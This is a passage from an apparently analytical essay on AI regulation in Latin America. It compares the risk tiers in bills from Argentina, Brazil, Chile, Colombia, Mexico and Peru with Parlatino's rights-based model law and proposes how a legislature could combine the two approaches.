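National legislators have mostly preferred tiers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Regulation in Latin America*, a comparison from 2025, covers bills in five countries and draft regulations for Peru's 2023 AI law. All six texts classify AI by risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative Table* gives these classes:

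| Country | Text | Risk classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Argentina** | Bill S-2573/2024 | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal or none |
| **Brazil** | Bill PL 2338/2023 | Excessive, high |
| **Chile** | Bill 16821-19 | Unacceptable, high, limited, no apparent risk |
| **Colombia** | Bill PL 43/2025 | Prohibited, high, limited, low |
| **Mexico** | Bill LXVI/1PPO-1170 | Unacceptable, high, limited |
| **Peru** | Draft regulations of Law 31814 | Unacceptable, high, medium, low |

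Risk classes with similar names can have very different rules. Mexico's bill defines an unacceptable class but does not expressly ban the systems in it. It also seems to reserve high-risk systems for public security bodies and the armed forces, so the army might be able to use a system that a hospital could not.

Brazil's bill has the most detailed bans of the six. Its "excessive risk" class covers AI systems for these purposes:

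- manipulating people in ways that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to influence their behaviour harmfully
- profiling people to estimate how likely they are to commit crimes
- producing or spreading material that shows or promotes child sexual abuse
- letting public authorities score people on personality or social behaviour in a disproportionate or illegitimate way
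- operating as autonomous weapons
- identifying people live and at a distance in public places, with exceptions such as criminal investigations and searches for missing people

The item on weapons goes beyond both the EU list and Parlatino's articles. The item on scoring is narrower than the EU's because it leaves out private companies.

*Por medio del cual se regula la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (2025), a bill drafted by Colombia's science ministry, Minciencias, takes a different approach and defines its prohibited class in general terms. The class covers systems "capable of overriding human capacity", systems designed to control or suppress a person's will, and systems used to discriminate on grounds such as race, gender or political opinion. The first phrase is too loose for a ban, because a chess program arguably fits it.

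Colombia's high-risk class includes systems that may significantly affect fundamental rights, and systems that make decisions without human oversight in health care, justice, public security, or financial and social services. Recommendation engines and programs that imitate human conversation are limited risk, so their operators must tell people they are dealing with AI and let them opt out or switch it off. Video games are low risk.

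Most of these texts are still bills. Brazil's Senate has passed PL 2338/2023, but the lower house has been slow to take it up. In June 2026 the lower house's president, Hugo Motta, said the deputy in charge was still writing the report on the bill and a vote would depend on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections. On 1 October the bill was still in the lower house, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). There was still no sign of a vote by early December.

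Chile may abandon the tiers in its AI bill. The bill dates from Gabriel Boric's government, and President José Antonio Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, has called it "incongruente" (inconsistent). She objects that it follows European legislation centred on preventing risks and on prohibitions, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In late August the government was about to propose replacing the whole text with one inspired by the United States and Singapore. By November the bill was advancing in the Senate, and the aim was to make rules proportional to each technology's context and actual impact, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). That aim could fit a lighter set of tiers or none.

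In Colombia, a bill lapses if it doesn't get its first debate within one legislative year or become law within two. The government introduced its bill in the 2025–26 year, so the bill had until June 2026 to get its first debate and has until June 2027 to become law. Anyone who wants to use it as a template would need to check whether it is still before Congress.

Peru has gone furthest with tiers. In September 2025, its government approved the final regulations, which list forbidden uses and include a high-risk class. El Salvador also has an AI law, from early 2025, but its main purpose is to promote the technology.

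A bill that resembles the model law may just share its sources. The Future of Privacy Forum found that some of the bills refer explicitly to UNESCO's Recommendation or the OECD's AI principles, and that the bills' risk tiers seem to be partly based on the EU AI Act. Brazil's bill is also older than Parlatino's text. The Mercosur recommendation is much better evidence of Parlatino's influence than any such resemblance. *El desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial*, by Saucedo Fernández and Schtivelband Guindi, describes the Latin American debate as fragmented, with no common regional strategy, a problem a model law could help with.

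### The case for general rights

General rights can cover uses that nobody foresaw. Parlatino's clause on personal integrity, for example, was written before fake-nude apps were widespread but still covers them, while the EU had to amend its list of bans to do so. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise considers a framework of principles flexible because it leaves room for later rules as AI evolves.

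Because of this flexibility, two judges could read the same clause differently, and an app's maker might have to wait years for a higher court to settle the matter. Tiered laws can be flexible too. Most of the bills in the comparison have an authority decide which systems are high risk, using criteria in the law. So although the speed of change is a good argument against a fixed list, it is a weak argument against having any list.

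A second advantage is that a country can start applying a law of general rights with the courts it already has. Brazil's bill, by contrast, would create a national system for AI governance under the data protection authority, with sector regulators, a permanent council and a committee of specialists. Few small countries could staff such a system, and the region has many small countries. Aruba, a Parlatino member, has little more than 100,000 people. At the March 2024 meeting, Eduard Braam, a senator from Curaçao, pointed out that countries in the region lack basics such as access to water.

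But general rights leave victims and judges to do much of the work of finding out what an AI system does, and they may know even less about it than a small regulator would. A short list of high-risk uses could make a regulator's job easier, since two inspectors could ignore spam filters and concentrate on hospitals and banks. Once the EU's high-risk duties begin, a small country could also accept the documents that companies prepare for Europe. As in López Cabrera's example, though, a diagnostic tool that works well on Swiss patients may still fail in Panama.

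### The case for tiers

The Boric government in Chile, the Colombian government and the Brazilian senator Rodrigo Pacheco all introduced tiered bills. The strongest argument for these bills is that they make companies act before anyone gets hurt. Brazil's bill would require a preliminary risk assessment of every AI system before it is sold or used. Organisations that use high-risk systems would also have to submit an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people. Parlatino's text requires a hiring firm to act against bias from the start, but the firm does not have to show anyone what it has done.

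Tiers can also make the law more predictable, if legislators define them well. Peru's draft regulations automatically treated AI for employment decisions as high risk, so a firm that made a hiring tool would know that its tool was high risk. Brazil's bill has at least ten criteria for high risk, including whether a system unlawfully or abusively produces legal effects that impair access to essential services. A firm might not know whether its system met that criterion until a court ruled on it.

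Lincolao's criticism is more basic, because duties that apply before any harm occurs cost money even if the harm never happens. It is strongest against rules that apply to everyone. Argentina's bill, for example, would require all public and private bodies that develop or use AI to enter their systems in a national register, whatever the risk, so a bakery with a chatbot would have to describe the chatbot's algorithmic structure. The criticism is a poor argument against tiers in general, since their main purpose is to spare harmless systems such duties. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026), experts warn that Chile will find it difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

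Tiered laws also make it possible to punish people for banned uses, because they state the bans in advance, but only if the wording is precise. A Colombian court fining someone for a system "capable of overriding human capacity" would face much the same problem of legality as a court relying on Parlatino's Article 2.

A country can combine rights with risk tiers, as Brazil's bill does. The bill gives everyone rights to information, privacy, human participation in decisions and freedom from discrimination, whatever a system's risk. It adds rights to an explanation, to challenge a decision and to human review if a system is high risk or has relevant legal effects.

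That combination is better than either approach alone, but copying it from Brazil's bill would weaken some of the rights in Parlatino's model law. Brazil's right to an explanation has an exception for trade secrets, which Parlatino's lacks. Brazil's bill also excuses companies from human review if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as they find another effective way to re-examine the decision. A legislature that started from the model law could keep its wider rights and use tiers only to add duties.

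### What a legislature would have to write

The tests for each tier could go in a new article after Article 5. That article's clause on human review already contains part of a test for high risk, which is whether a decision affects someone's personal development and rights. The legislature could apply this test to any system that makes or strongly influences such decisions, including a tool that only ranks job applicants. It should also list uses that are always high risk, such as hiring, credit, welfare and medical diagnosis. Most companies could then check the list to see whether their systems were high risk, and the test would cover uses missing from it. Systems that were not on the list and did not meet the test would have only the general duties in Article 5, unless the legislature wanted a middle tier for chatbots.

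A country could place each ban next to the right it protects, with social scoring under privacy and harmful manipulation under personal integrity. Autonomous weapons would need a separate clause. For live facial recognition, the law would have to specify which crimes justify its use, who must approve it and how long it may last. These bans would make Article 9 much more useful, because they would settle whether the harm was unlawful. The legislature should also let associations sue on behalf of a group.

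**Duties for makers and users.** Article 5 would need separate definitions of the firm that builds a system and the one that uses it. The law could then require the maker of a high-risk system to test it, document it and make human oversight possible, and require the user to supervise it, keep its logs and inform the people it affects. *Guía esencial para una ley de inteligencia artificial*, Giandana Gigena's guide for the digital rights group Access Now, recommends that a Latin American law include human rights impact studies, which could be a duty for both maker and user. The codes of conduct in item 7.16 could supply the technical detail if the law made them binding for high-risk systems. Article 10 would have to set out how the maker and the user share the cost of repairing damage.

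A country would need a way to update its lists of high-risk and banned uses. Item 7.3(f) already gives the authority the task of following new developments in AI, and item 7.3(c) lets it issue general regulations. The legislature could build on these powers by letting the authority add high-risk uses after a public consultation, with a review at least every two years. This would address the drafters' concern about the pace of change. Only the legislature should be able to add bans, because they limit what people may do and carry the heaviest penalties. Article 2 would need a sentence making its wide latitude subject to the new rules, or a company could cite that latitude as a defence.

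A country would have to write its own penalty provisions, because item 7.3(d) lets the authority punish infractions "in accordance with legal provisions" that the model law leaves to the country. The statute itself should define the offences and set maximum fines, with higher maximums for banned uses than for missing paperwork. It should also let officials demand documents, test systems and take them off the market. Article 12, on procedure, could stay much as it is.

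Under Article 13, the law takes effect on publication. That would be reasonable for most of the bans, but a country would need to set a later date for the duties on high-risk systems, to give makers and users time to prepare and the authority time to hire staff. Otherwise, a hospital could break the law on the day it is published by failing to keep records that its software was never designed to produce.
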